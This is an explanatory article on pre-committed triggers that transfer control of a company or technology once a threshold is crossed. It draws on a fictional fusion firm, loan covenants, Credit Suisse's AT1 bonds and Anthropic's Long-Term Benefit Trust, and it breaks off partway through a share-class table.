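# Pre-committed triggers that transfer control of a technology once it crosses a threshold

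## What a control trigger is and what it is made of

A control trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, that moves ownership or decision rights over a company or a technology to someone else when a stated event occurs. Lenders have long used such rules to gain new rights over a business when it breaks a promise about its finances. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence have adopted them more recently. Anthropic gave a trust the power to elect a growing share of its board. From 2019 until April 2026, OpenAI's agreements with its investor Microsoft contained terms that would change the two companies' rights once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

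An invented company makes the parts easier to see. Dunmore hopes to sell fusion reactors. It has no revenue yet, and its investors choose all five members of its board. The founders think that a firm supplying much of the world's electricity should not answer to investors alone, so they write a rule with five pieces:

- The threshold is the event or number whose crossing sets off the trigger. Dunmore's is revenue above $10 billion in a financial year.
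- The verifier is the person or body that decides whether the company has crossed the threshold. Here it is Dunmore's outside auditor.
- The rights that move are the power to elect three of the five directors.
- The holder is the party that receives those rights, in this case a trust whose stated purpose is safe and cheap electricity for the public.
- The amendment rule is the set of votes or consents needed to change or cancel the trigger. Dunmore requires two thirds of the investors' shares plus the consent of the trust.

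### The company law underneath

Dunmore, like Anthropic and many other American companies, is a Delaware corporation. Its stockholders own it, but under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board of directors manages the business. The stockholders' main power is to elect and remove directors, so whoever can elect most of the board indirectly controls the company.

A company may issue several classes of share with different rights. It sets those rights out in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. The certificate may give one class the right to elect particular directors, and then only that class can remove them without cause. So Dunmore can create a class that has almost no claim on its profits but a great deal of power over its board.

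The certificate can also contain the trigger. Under the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, a company may make the voting power of its shares depend on facts outside the certificate, provided that the certificate clearly states how those facts affect voting power. These facts include any event, or a determination by any person or body, even the company. The law therefore allows both a threshold and a verifier. *Chancery Court Upholds Identity-Based Voting Within Single Class of Stock* (Leary, Strauss and Barnett, 2023) describes a Delaware ruling that interpreted this law to let voting power depend on a formula, or even on the shareholder's identity, as long as the same rule covers every share in the class.

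Two further legal forms recur in AI governance. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, ordinary directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must also, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. This duty is soft, because directors satisfy it if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment could approve it. Only stockholders with at least 2 percent of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue over it. PBC status widens what directors must consider but does not transfer power to anyone.

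The other form is the purpose trust. In any trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's founding document directs. They usually do so for named people, who can go to court if the trustees misbehave. A purpose trust instead serves a stated purpose. The traditional common law refused to recognise such a trust unless the purpose was charitable, but a Delaware statute makes it valid. The law firm Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025) describes growing use of purpose trusts for the stewardship of businesses, alongside older uses such as maintaining a car collection. Since a purpose trust may have no beneficiary to complain, someone else has to police it. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 103*, signed in August 2025, gives that person the title of "enforcer". It also confirms that the founding document may reserve standing, the legal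 right to bring a case, to the enforcer or another chosen person.

### Changing one piece at a time

Dunmore's founders could replace the $10 billion revenue threshold with "when fusion becomes essential to the electricity supply". That is closer to what worries them, but nobody could say on which day it happened. An auditor can measure revenue, but Dunmore could become essential to a small country's grid on $2 billion a year, or stay under the threshold for a decade by selling through a partner that books the revenue. The founders must also decide what happens if revenue later falls to $8 billion. Without a sunset, a condition on which a special right expires, the trust keeps control of the board.

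A good threshold can fail if the wrong party verifies it. Delaware law would allow Dunmore's own board to certify the revenue figure, but then the directors who stand to lose their majority would decide whether the threshold had been crossed. Naming an outsider helps, though it then matters how much room the outsider has for judgment. Banks have faced this question with contingent convertible bonds, debts that turn into shares or shrink in value when the issuing bank gets into trouble. Avdjiev, Kartasheva and Bogdanova (2013), in *CoCos*, distinguish mechanical triggers, which depend on a capital ratio, from discretionary ones, which depend on a regulator's view of the bank's solvency. Accounting ratios can lag badly. Citibank's stayed comfortably above the required minimum in 2008 even when its stock market value had fallen to 1 percent of its risk-weighted assets, so a bond with even a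 high accounting trigger would not have converted before the government's rescue. Market prices move faster, but bondholders who would gain from conversion can bet against the shares and push the price down to the trigger. A regulator can ignore a misleading number, but this leaves everyone unsure when the trigger will fire. Investors seem to care about that uncertainty. In the research behind VoxEU's *The real consequences of CoCo issuance*, the cost of insuring against a bank's default fell significantly only when its bonds had a mechanical trigger as well as a discretionary one.

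A trigger can transfer rights other than board seats. Dunmore could give the trust only a veto over the sale of the company, which would let it block a bad buyer but not a bad reactor design. Dunmore could also leave the trust with two of the five board seats but give it a majority of the votes, because a Delaware certificate may give some directors more votes than others. If each of the trust's two directors casts two votes, they outvote the other three by four to three. Even then, the trustees only choose the people who run Dunmore, and those people may disappoint them.

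If the holder were a bank, it would fill the same three seats with directors who want the loan repaid, and a government would fill them with people who change with elections. A purpose trust is attractive because it has no loan to protect and no voters to please. For the same reason, the choice of the first trustees and the enforcer matters so much.

The security of the trigger depends on how the certificate can be amended. The online law textbook Open Casebook notes that a certificate is not a "forever" contract. By default, under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter, the board must propose a change and holders of a majority of the voting stock must approve it. Any class whose special rights the change would harm also gets a separate vote. The trust's protection therefore depends on when it receives its special shares.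 If it holds them from the start, with a right to elect directors that takes effect once revenue passes $10 billion, the board and the investors cannot delete that right without the trust's consent. If the certificate merely provides that Dunmore will issue the shares on the day of the crossing, the class has no shareholders to vote before then, and the board and investors can cancel the arrangement without the trust. Dunmore's two-thirds requirement adds further protection, because under Delaware law only the same two-thirds vote can lower it.

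### Automatic or chosen, at once or in steps

Some triggers transfer control automatically, while others give the holder a right to take control, which has no effect until it is used. The wording can decide which, as in the Illinois Appellate Court case *Mahrenholz v. County Board of School Trustees* (1981). In 1941 a couple named Hutton gave a school district a plot "to be used for school purpose only; otherwise to revert to Grantors herein." Classes ended in 1973 and the district used the building for storage. The Huttons' son did nothing to take the land back, and in 1977 he signed his interest over to a neighbouring family. The judges explained that if the deed made the return automatic, the son had owned the plot from the moment school use stopped and could pass it on. If it gave him only a right to re-enter, he owned nothing until he acted and had no right he could sell. They read the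 deed as automatic, partly because it did not say that the grantors "may" re-enter. Their reasoning assumed that "school purpose" ended when classes did, though the district might well have argued that storage was also a school purpose.

Dunmore's founders face the same choice. If the trust's shares gain their votes automatically on the day the auditor signs the accounts, control transfers even if the trustees are too timid to act. If the trustees must first give notice, they can withhold it when the crossing is a fluke, such as a single year of unusual energy prices. But they may also be pressured never to give it, and the longer they wait, the more normal the old arrangement looks. An automatic trigger shifts that pressure to the auditor, because it still depends on the auditor's signature.

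A transfer can also happen in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped draft the trust's design, describes a plan for the trust to elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or the company met fundraising milestones. If Dunmore handed over one seat at $1 billion, another at $5 billion and a third at $10 billion, the trustees would learn the business before they controlled it. Going from $9.9 billion to $10 billion would take them from two seats to three, rather than from no influence to full control. But the incumbents would keep their majority until the third seat changed hands, and would meanwhile serve alongside newcomers whose consent they might later want for an amendment.

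### How a safety commitment differs

AI companies have more often promised to change their conduct at a threshold than to hand over control. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes rules that require a developer to have certain protections in place if its AI model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the protections are not ready. Such a rule has a threshold and needs a verifier, but it has no holder, because the same people stay in charge. Dunmore's equivalent would be a promise to build a second containment wall once revenue passes $10 billion.

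Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-known example. In its first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to develop stronger safeguards, which it activated in May 2025. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy, having found preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old text had given the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast", although Anthropic had always been free to revise it.

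By July 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect, the policy had gone through nine versions, many with only small changes. Anthropic itself set the thresholds, judged whether its models had crossed them and amended the text. A control trigger should give at least one of those jobs to someone else. If Dunmore's board could cancel the trust's rights by itself, the trigger would bind the company no more tightly than a policy it can amend itself. A policy about conduct can also transfer a few decisions. Anthropic (2026) records that in April the company gave its own trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve its choice of reviewers.

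### Why anyone would commit early

Adopting the clause now would cost Dunmore's investors far less than waiting to see whether fusion works. Suppose they put the chance of ever reaching $10 billion in revenue at one in a thousand, and expect that losing control of the board at that point would cost them $5 billion. The clause then costs them about $5 million today. Once revenue reaches $9.9 billion, it would cost them nearly the full $5 billion, and they would have to vote for it. The directors will also have reasons to refuse by then, because they will have built the company, will probably believe they are its best stewards, and may have a rival close behind.

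Disagreement about the future can also help. The Carnegie Endowment argues that people who expect a dangerous capability soon and people who expect it never can sign the same conditional safety commitment, since the sceptics expect to give up little by signing. This argument only partly applies to control triggers, because the investors who believe most firmly in Dunmore expect the trigger to fire, and so expect to give up something substantial.

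Waiting for clarity has worked poorly in at least one case. Anthropic had hoped that by the time its models reached the higher capability levels, the dangers would be plain and governments would help coordinate a response. In February 2026 it reported that government action had been slow and that engagement was not arising by itself as AI crossed thresholds. But committing early means deciding with less knowledge. Anthropic had left the later levels of its 2023 policy largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away. Dunmore's founders may likewise find that they picked the wrong number, and a stricter amendment rule would make that mistake harder to fix.

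### Where the views part

People who favour moving control disagree about who should get it. In lending, it goes to the creditors, who have money at stake. Some AI developers and their lawyers prefer a trust bound to a mission. Other proposals would send profits above a ceiling to the public, or give decisions to a government or an international body. There is also an argument for not transferring control at all, because guardians of a mission can do more harm than the owners they displace. Much of the dispute is about whether the parties will keep the bargain once they stand to lose a lot by it, who can enforce it if both sides want to drop it, and whether anyone can measure the threshold. Dunmore's auditor could measure it from the accounts, but the verifier of a clause that depends on AGI has nothing so simple to count.

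## Finance: contracts that move control when a number is crossed

Lenders put control triggers into ordinary loan contracts, and these triggers fire often. In *Creditor Control Rights, Corporate Governance, and Firm Value*, Nini, Smith and Sufi (2012) examined the regulatory filings of all American nonfinancial companies from 1996 to 2008. Each year, between 10 and 20 percent reported being in breach of a financial promise to a lender. Most were still paying their debts, but the breach gave the lender power over how they ran the business. The case that preset triggers can work starts with finance because it has both a theory of why they should and decades of data on what happens when they fire.

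### Why control should depend on how things turn out

The theory comes from Aghion and Bolton's *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (1992). In their model, a founder has a project but no money, and an investor has money and cares only about financial returns. The founder also cares about what economists call private benefits, which can't be paid out as a dividend, such as running the company or seeing an idea through. The two can't write a contract that covers every future decision, so they have to agree on who will decide.

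Suppose the project needs 90 from the investor. Later, the founder and the investor learn whether things have gone well or badly, which are equally likely. Whoever is in control then chooses between continuing with the founder's plan and restructuring the business, perhaps by selling parts of it. The investor receives all the money either way.

| | Good state | Bad state |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 in money, plus a private benefit of 40 to the founder | 30 in money, plus a private benefit of 40 to the founder |
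| Restructure | 110 in money | 90 in money |

With the private benefit included, continuing is better in the good state (140 against 110) and restructuring is better in the bad state (90 against 70).

- If the founder always has control, the founder wants to continue in both states. In the good state the investor gets 100. In the bad state the investor would get only 30, but can offer the founder money to accept a restructuring. The founder will want at least 40 to give up the private benefit, which leaves the investor at most 50 of the 90. The average of 100 and 50 is 75. That is less than the 90 the investor must put in, so the project never gets its money.
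- If the investor always has control, the investor restructures in both states and collects 110 or 90, an average of 100. The project gets its money, but the restructuring in the good state is a mistake. It earns the investor an extra 10 and costs the founder 40. The founder would happily pay the investor 10 to leave the plan alone, but has no cash.
- If control passes to the investor only in the bad state, the founder continues in the good state and the investor restructures in the bad one. The investor gets 100 or 90, an average of 95, which covers the 90. Both choices are also the right ones.

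The founder agrees to give up control if the project goes badly, because otherwise it would not get funded at all. Both parties prefer this trigger at the start, which is a stronger argument for it than "someone should step in when things go wrong".

The result depends on the set-up. If the investor's claim stopped at 95, as a lender's would, the investor would get 95 in the good state whether or not the business continued, and would have no reason to interfere. Permanent investor control would then work about as well. Aghion and Bolton allow for this by first asking whether the contract can make the two parties want the same thing, and considering who should have control only where it cannot. Vauhkonen (2002), in *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, showed that their main result on contingent control also needs a condition they had not stated. But later models still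 support the basic idea. In Yerramilli's (2011) model, the optimal contract either always gives the investor control or lets the manager keep it if and only if interim performance is good.

A real contract has to use a number that tracks the state, because it cannot refer to "the bad state" directly, and the number will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it is wrong a fifth of the time in each state. In a good state that looks bad, the investor takes over and wrongly restructures, collecting 110. In a bad state that looks good, the founder stays in control and the investor has to pay 40 for the restructuring, keeping 50. The investor's average return falls from 95 to 92, which is still enough to fund the project. It drops below the required 90 only when the number is wrong more than a third of the time. A threshold can therefore be fairly crude and still be worth having, but if it is little better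 than chance, the investor's return is again too low to fund the project.

### A loan covenant, step by step

In lending, the number usually comes from the borrower's accounts. A covenant is a promise in a loan contract, such as keeping debt below some multiple of earnings, that gives the lender new rights if the borrower breaks it. A springing covenant applies only once a condition is met. Dunmore, the fictional fusion company, might agree to a springing covenant once it has some earnings.

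Suppose Dunmore already owes $560 million on bonds, and a group of banks gives it a $200 million credit line that it can draw on when it likes. The contract's leverage test limits total debt to five times EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation). But the test applies only if Dunmore has more than 35 percent of the line, or $70 million, drawn on the last day of a quarter.

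1. At the end of March, Dunmore has drawn $40 million. Its total debt is $600 million and its EBITDA over the past year is $100 million, so its leverage is six times. That is over the limit, but the line is less than 35 percent drawn, so the test does not apply and there is no breach.
2. In May a reactor runs late and Dunmore draws another $50 million to pay its suppliers. It has now drawn $90 million.
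3. On 30 June the test applies for the first time. Debt is $650 million and leverage is 6.5 times, so Dunmore is in breach, even though it has not missed a payment.
4. Dunmore's finance chief has to tell the banks. Borrowers file regular compliance reports, often every quarter, and must report a breach at once, as Chava and Roberts (2008), in *How Does Financing Impact Investment?*, explain.
5. The banks may now refuse further lending and demand their money back. They will probably do neither. They are more likely to waive the breach in return for a fee, a higher interest rate, more collateral, monthly reports or a limit on what Dunmore spends on new reactors.

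The contract thus has two thresholds. The leverage ratio is a rough sign of whether Dunmore is in trouble. The 35 percent condition gives the banks a say only when Dunmore has borrowed enough on the line for them to have much at stake.

Dunmore could avoid the test by repaying $20 million on 29 June, which would bring its drawings down to exactly $70 million, and borrowing the money again in July. Its leverage would still be 6.3 times. A contract can deal with this by measuring average drawings over the quarter, but only if its drafters anticipated the problem.

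The leverage ratio also has no single definition. A cap on debt relative to EBITDA was the most common covenant in Chava and Roberts's loan data, appearing in 7,544 loans, but they left it out of their study because "debt" may mean all debt in one contract, only long-term debt in another and only secured debt in a third. This works for lenders because each contract defines its own terms. Anyone hoping to borrow a ready-made definition for something harder to count than debt may not find one.

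### What lenders do with the control

Chava and Roberts examined whether the transfer of control changes what companies do, or whether breaches merely happen to companies that were already cutting back. They used loans that began between 1994 and 2005 and had a covenant setting a minimum for either net worth or the current ratio, which compares a company's short-term assets with its short-term debts. Both covenants have standard definitions. The net worth sample covered 1,100 companies and the current ratio sample 499.

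In the current ratio sample, investment in plant and equipment averaged 8.6 percent of existing capital per quarter before a breach and 5.1 percent after it. Lenders cannot have caused the whole drop, since companies near a breach tend to be doing badly. So Chava and Roberts used a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden jump at the threshold. If a covenant requires net worth of $1 billion, a company with $1.05 billion and one with $0.95 billion should be much alike, except that the second company's lender has gained new rights. Across both samples, the breach itself cut investment by about 1 percent of capital per quarter, or 13 percent of its earlier level. The estimate barely changed when they kept only the companies close to the threshold.

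The drop in investment varied a lot around this average. Investment fell by 1.7 percent of capital at companies borrowing from a lender for the first time, and by 0.2 percent at those that had a history with theirs. It fell by 2.3 percent where there was a single lender and 0.3 percent where there was a large group of them. Companies with a lot of cash cut back more than companies with little, which is more consistent with lenders worrying about how managers would spend the cash than with companies being short of money. The lenders seem to have used their power mostly where they had reason to distrust the managers.

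Lenders seldom needed to respond to a breached covenant by declaring a default or demanding immediate repayment. In 2003, for example, the lenders of the restaurant company Chart House Enterprises waived its breach of two covenants. The company then put off major remodelling of its restaurants while discussions continued. Some of the lenders whom Chava and Roberts interviewed admitted to "advising" managers to spend less.

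Chava and Roberts warn against reading the cuts as either good or bad for the companies, because a lender can stop a wasteful project or a promising one. Nini, Smith and Sufi have better evidence. They found that after a breach companies made fewer acquisitions, reduced their debt, paid less to shareholders and replaced their chief executives more often. In the 2009 version of their paper, they also found that more companies hired turnaround specialists. Operating performance and share prices then improved, and Nini and colleagues concluded that the lenders' actions had raised the value of the average company in breach.

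Some of that recovery would have happened anyway, since companies breach covenants when their results are unusually poor, and such results tend to be followed by better ones. An ordinary rebound is a weaker explanation for the gains in share prices. Shareholders should anticipate a rebound and price it in straight away, yet share values kept rising by roughly 0.5 percent a month, according to a summary in *Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms*. The same paper notes that early research found breaches costly to shareholders, so the question is not entirely settled. Mariano and Tribo present evidence that creditors who gain influence after a breach sometimes support investment rather than cut it, depending on the company's growth prospects.

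My reading of this record would be too generous if it ignored how early the triggers fire.

Lenders leave borrowers little covenant slack, which Ferracuti (2024) defines as the distance between the actual figure and the threshold. In Chava and Roberts's samples, about a third of the companies breached a covenant at some point, typically halfway through the loan. Many of these breaches were minor, and the lender could waive them. When a trigger fires often and with small consequences, both sides get practice in using it, which they cannot get from a trigger meant to fire once in a company's life.

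### Venture capital, where control also moves back

Venture capital contracts look even more like Aghion and Bolton's. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, studied 213 investments by 14 venture capital firms in 119 young companies. The contracts dealt separately with rights to cash, board seats, votes and liquidation proceeds, and often tied them to financial measures of performance, such as earnings before interest and tax, or to non-financial ones.

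If the company did badly, the venture capitalists generally got full control. As it did better, the founders kept or gained more control. If it did very well, the venture capitalists kept their share of the money but gave up most of their control. Contracts commonly arrange this last transfer through preferred shares that become ordinary shares, and lose their special rights, when the company lists on the stock market at a high enough price.

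This evidence shows which contracts experienced investors choose to sign, but not whether their companies do better as a result. Still, the investors had their clients' money at stake and wrote such contracts repeatedly, so they presumably found the triggers useful.

Loans and venture contracts give outsiders control when a company disappoints and leave the founders in charge when it succeeds. Dunmore's trigger instead takes control from the incumbents when the company succeeds. This difference matters because a company in breach of a covenant needs its lender's patience and will make concessions to get it, whereas Dunmore with $10 billion in revenue would need very little from its trust.

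### Credit Suisse and the bonds that vanished

Contingent convertible bonds are bank debts that, in the older design, turn into shares when a threshold is crossed. The prospect of having their shares diluted should, in theory, discourage existing shareholders from letting managers take wild risks. *A Pecking Order in Contingent Convertible Bond Financing*, by Allen, Golfari and Won, describes another design, developed by banks around 2013, in which the principal is written down instead. Holders of these bonds take a loss and receive no shares or votes in exchange, so they have a strong reason to fight the trigger when the threshold is open to argument.

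Even a bank may try to avoid setting off the triggers in its own bonds. In 2016 Deutsche Bank's capital ratio came close to the trigger levels of some of its bonds. Its share price fell by more than 40 percent in two months, and the bank offered to buy back billions of euros and dollars of its debt to avoid the trigger, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute.

Credit Suisse had issued write-down bonds that counted towards its regulatory capital as "Additional Tier 1", or AT1. Their terms provided for a complete write-down in a "Viability Event". *AT1 Write-Down and Conversion Triggers* (2023), a note by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that such an event depended on determinations by FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. On 19 March 2023, as depositors withdrew their money, the authorities arranged for rival bank UBS to take over Credit Suisse. The same day, FINMA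 ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Shareholders, who normally lose everything before creditors lose anything, kept around $3 billion.

FINMA (2023) explained that the terms called for a write-down if the bank received extraordinary government support, and Credit Suisse had just received emergency loans with a federal guarantee. The government had also amended an emergency ordinance that day to authorise the write-down.

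About 3,000 investors appealed, and on 1 October 2025 Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court ruled for the bondholders in the first of roughly 360 cases. The court's *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025) distinguishes liquidity, the cash a bank has to pay people withdrawing their money, from capital, which is what remains after its debts are subtracted from its assets. Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and the state's help had gone towards liquidity, so the court concluded that the Viability Event had never happened. It also held that the emergency ordinance was unconstitutional and gave FINMA no valid basis for its order. The court revoked the order but left open whether the bondholders should get their bonds back.

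It did not help FINMA that Credit Suisse itself had written in an email, on the afternoon of the rescue, that the terms did not allow a write-down, according to CDBF's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025). This commentary from a Swiss centre for banking law nonetheless criticises the ruling as too formal. Depositors had lost confidence in the whole bank, and a bank that loses its depositors will eventually run through its capital too. Without the write-down, either UBS would have walked away or the state would have had to offer a larger guarantee. The bonds had been trading at about 30 percent of face value before the weekend, so investors knew the risk. *The Credit Suisse CoCo Wipeout* (2023), by Kartasheva, Bolton and Jiang, also defends FINMA's decision, calling it "a healthy precedent". This is the same Bolton who worked out the theory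 of contingent control.

FINMA (2025) announced an appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the other cases are on hold until that court decides. The bond case was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). By then, the same court had sided with the government in two related disputes. In a shareholder's failed claim, it accepted that the conditions for emergency law existed during the rescue, as Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026) reports. It also upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse managers' bonuses. Those rulings may help FINMA on the question of legal powers, but they do not settle what the bond contract meant. In the United States, an appeals court rejected a suit by bondholders because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and not as a market participant, according to Corriere del Ticino's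 *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026).

More than three years after the trigger supposedly fired, it is still uncertain whether it did, largely because the wording left room to dispute what kind of state support counted. FINMA's dual role made the problem worse, because it had to judge whether the event had occurred while helping to arrange a rescue that depended on the answer. Switzerland has since tried to repair the rules. JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025) describes new provisions, published in October 2025, that define FINMA's powers in a viability event and rank AT1 holders ahead of shareholders.

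### Why the routine triggers are routine

Covenants avoid most of this trouble because someone measures the relevant number every few months. A borrower drifting towards its limit can see the breach coming, whereas Credit Suisse's regulator had only a weekend to act. A worried lender can also ask for monthly or even weekly reports.

The numbers also come from accounts that the company has to keep for its shareholders and the tax authorities. Auditors check the annual figures, and a manager who falsifies them risks far more than the loan, so lenders can rely on borrowers to report their own breaches. If the parties want a trigger based on something outside the accounts, they need another measure that neither side controls. Some catastrophe bonds, for example, use the strength of an earthquake.

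Finally, the lender has a financial reason to enforce. It may lose the money it lent if it responds late, and it can charge for a waiver if the breach turns out to be harmless. The trustees in Dunmore's plan would have no money at risk and would earn nothing extra by taking their seats, so they would need some other reason to be vigilant.

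## A trust that gains board seats over time: Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, deliberately reserved for trustees with no financial interest in the company. Over time, the trustees gained the right to elect most of the board. Anthropic explained this design in 2023, starting with externalities, the effects of a deal, good or bad, on people who took no part in it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it treats them, but the general public can't. Company law doesn't help the public much either, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay their directors in stock. Anthropic expected this arrangement to serve outsiders worse as a company's effects on them grew, and it thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology.

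Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, but its directors answered only to ordinary stockholders, and the trust was meant to change that. The company intended the trust mainly for extreme events. For example, the trustees could make sure that executives had good reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks, even if the delay might let a rival release one first. The company did not expect the trustees to interfere in ordinary business, where it thought profit and public benefit mostly went together.

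According to Morley and colleagues, the founders also saw few outside laws or norms restraining AI companies as they do makers of other powerful technologies. Yet they believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led commercially. A trust on top of a for-profit company suited both beliefs, because the company could raise money from investors without leaving them in charge.

This is a better argument against leaving control with stockholders than for giving it to trustees. Like Dunmore's trustees, Anthropic's have no money at risk, so they have to care about the mission for its own sake, or at least for the sake of their reputations. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, calling the selection of five such people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

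### How the trust gets its power

The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and it shares the company's purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. When Anthropic closed its Series C funding round in 2023, it created Class T shares, which carried almost no claim on profits, and gave them all to the trust. Like the trust in the safer version of Dunmore's plan, Anthropic's trust held its shares from the start, before most of their voting power took effect.

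The number of directors the trust could elect was to rise from one of five to three within four years, regardless of fundraising, so it could elect a majority by 2027. Anthropic said it was going slowly because it wanted room to correct an experimental design. It also thought that a company works best with few parties to satisfy while it is young, but needs more checks as it matures and affects society more.

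Every milestone was a date or a sum of money, and none measured what Anthropic's models could do, although the models' possible effects were the reason for having a trust. The trust would have had one director at most in 2023 even if a model had leapt ahead that year, and it would still have gained its majority on schedule if AI research had stalled. Money raised is some guide to capability, because stronger models usually cost more to train, but investors also pay for expectations. The milestones were crude, but they helped Anthropic avoid the kind of dispute that followed the Credit Suisse write-down, because no regulator has to decide whether a date has passed or a funding round has closed.

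Another of the trust's rights does depend partly on capability. The company must give the trustees advance notice of certain acts that could significantly change it or its business. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong from October 2026, describes the certificate of incorporation then in force. The acts requiring notice included transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. Notice is weaker than a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, credits the trust with the power to block important decisions, but loops assumes that the trustees would have to do this through the directors they elect.

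The trustees also have a broad right to ask the company for information and resources, though the company can refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense. This right matters because the trustees are outsiders, and they can hardly judge whether the directors are handling a dangerous model well without knowing what it can do.

Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviews. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms, and they must consult the company's directors and chief executive before doing so. The founders' involvement in choosing the original group could have helped preserve the mission, Frazier told Stokel-Walker, but it also raises the question of how independent the trustees are.

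### A lock that was meant to tighten

The amendment rule had to allow for mistakes without letting the company discard the trust when it became inconvenient. Anthropic called the whole arrangement an experiment and wrote that "we are empiricists and want to see how it works". Morley and colleagues describe three ways of changing the trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change.
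- The trustees and the board could agree on one, but only until the trust could elect most of the board. After that, the trustees would have been making agreements with directors they had chosen themselves.
- A supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic called the last of these routes a "failsafe". The supermajority it required would grow as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience with the trust and its technology would be more dangerous. According to an automated fact check on the Longterm Wiki, a reference website, one form of the threshold before November 2025 was 75 percent of a defined part of the voting power or, alternatively, majorities of the founders' and preferred stock.

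A rising threshold is a sensible answer to a problem that Dunmore's founders also faced. In the first year, the founders know least about whether the trust works, and the trust has the least power to lose, so making it fairly easy to amend does little damage. Once the company is enormously valuable, its stockholders have much more to gain from removing the trust, and the higher threshold makes that harder. This protection depends on the votes staying spread among people who disagree, because a few allies with enough stock could meet even a very high threshold.

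### Filling the seats

The trust's right to elect directors had little effect until the trustees found people to serve. An early version of the trust, written into Anthropic's investment documents in 2021, was due to elect its first director in 2023. The software executive Jay Kreps became that director in May 2024. Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings followed in May 2025, and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House, in February 2026. Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). By then the board had grown to seven members, four of them appointed by the trust.

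They kept that majority for only about a month. Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, as loops suggests, and the trust had still not replaced him on 7 October. For more than four months, the board had three directors elected by the trust and three by stockholders. Under the certificate then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore decide any vote that split the trust's directors from the others, even though one of the board's main jobs is to oversee him.

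The delay may be due to the difficulty of finding suitable directors. They must understand the business and have no stake in a rival, a customer or a supplier, and AI touches so many industries that few people probably qualify. But trustees who lose no money by waiting can let a search drag on, and each month of searching left Anthropic's existing managers with more power than the design intended.

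The trustees have also changed. The first were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and Zach Robinson, who then ran the charity Effective Ventures US. By October 2026 only Shah, the chair, was still serving. Christiano had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation the month before. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining the trust, but he was no longer among the trustees Lichtenberg (2026) listed in October in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Besides Shah, they were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and the Harvard physicist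 Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty.

None of these four made their name in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That describes its members fairly, but it need not be a criticism. When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, it noted that he had led the central bank through the 2008 financial crisis. Executives may find someone with that record harder to pressure than a specialist who has spent a career among them. The trustees would still have to rely on advisers to judge when to trust a technical reassurance.

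### The structure at the listing

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026 and became a public company on 19 November. In September it had asked shareholders to approve special voting shares for its seven co-founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The structure laid out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has five classes of common stock:

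| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
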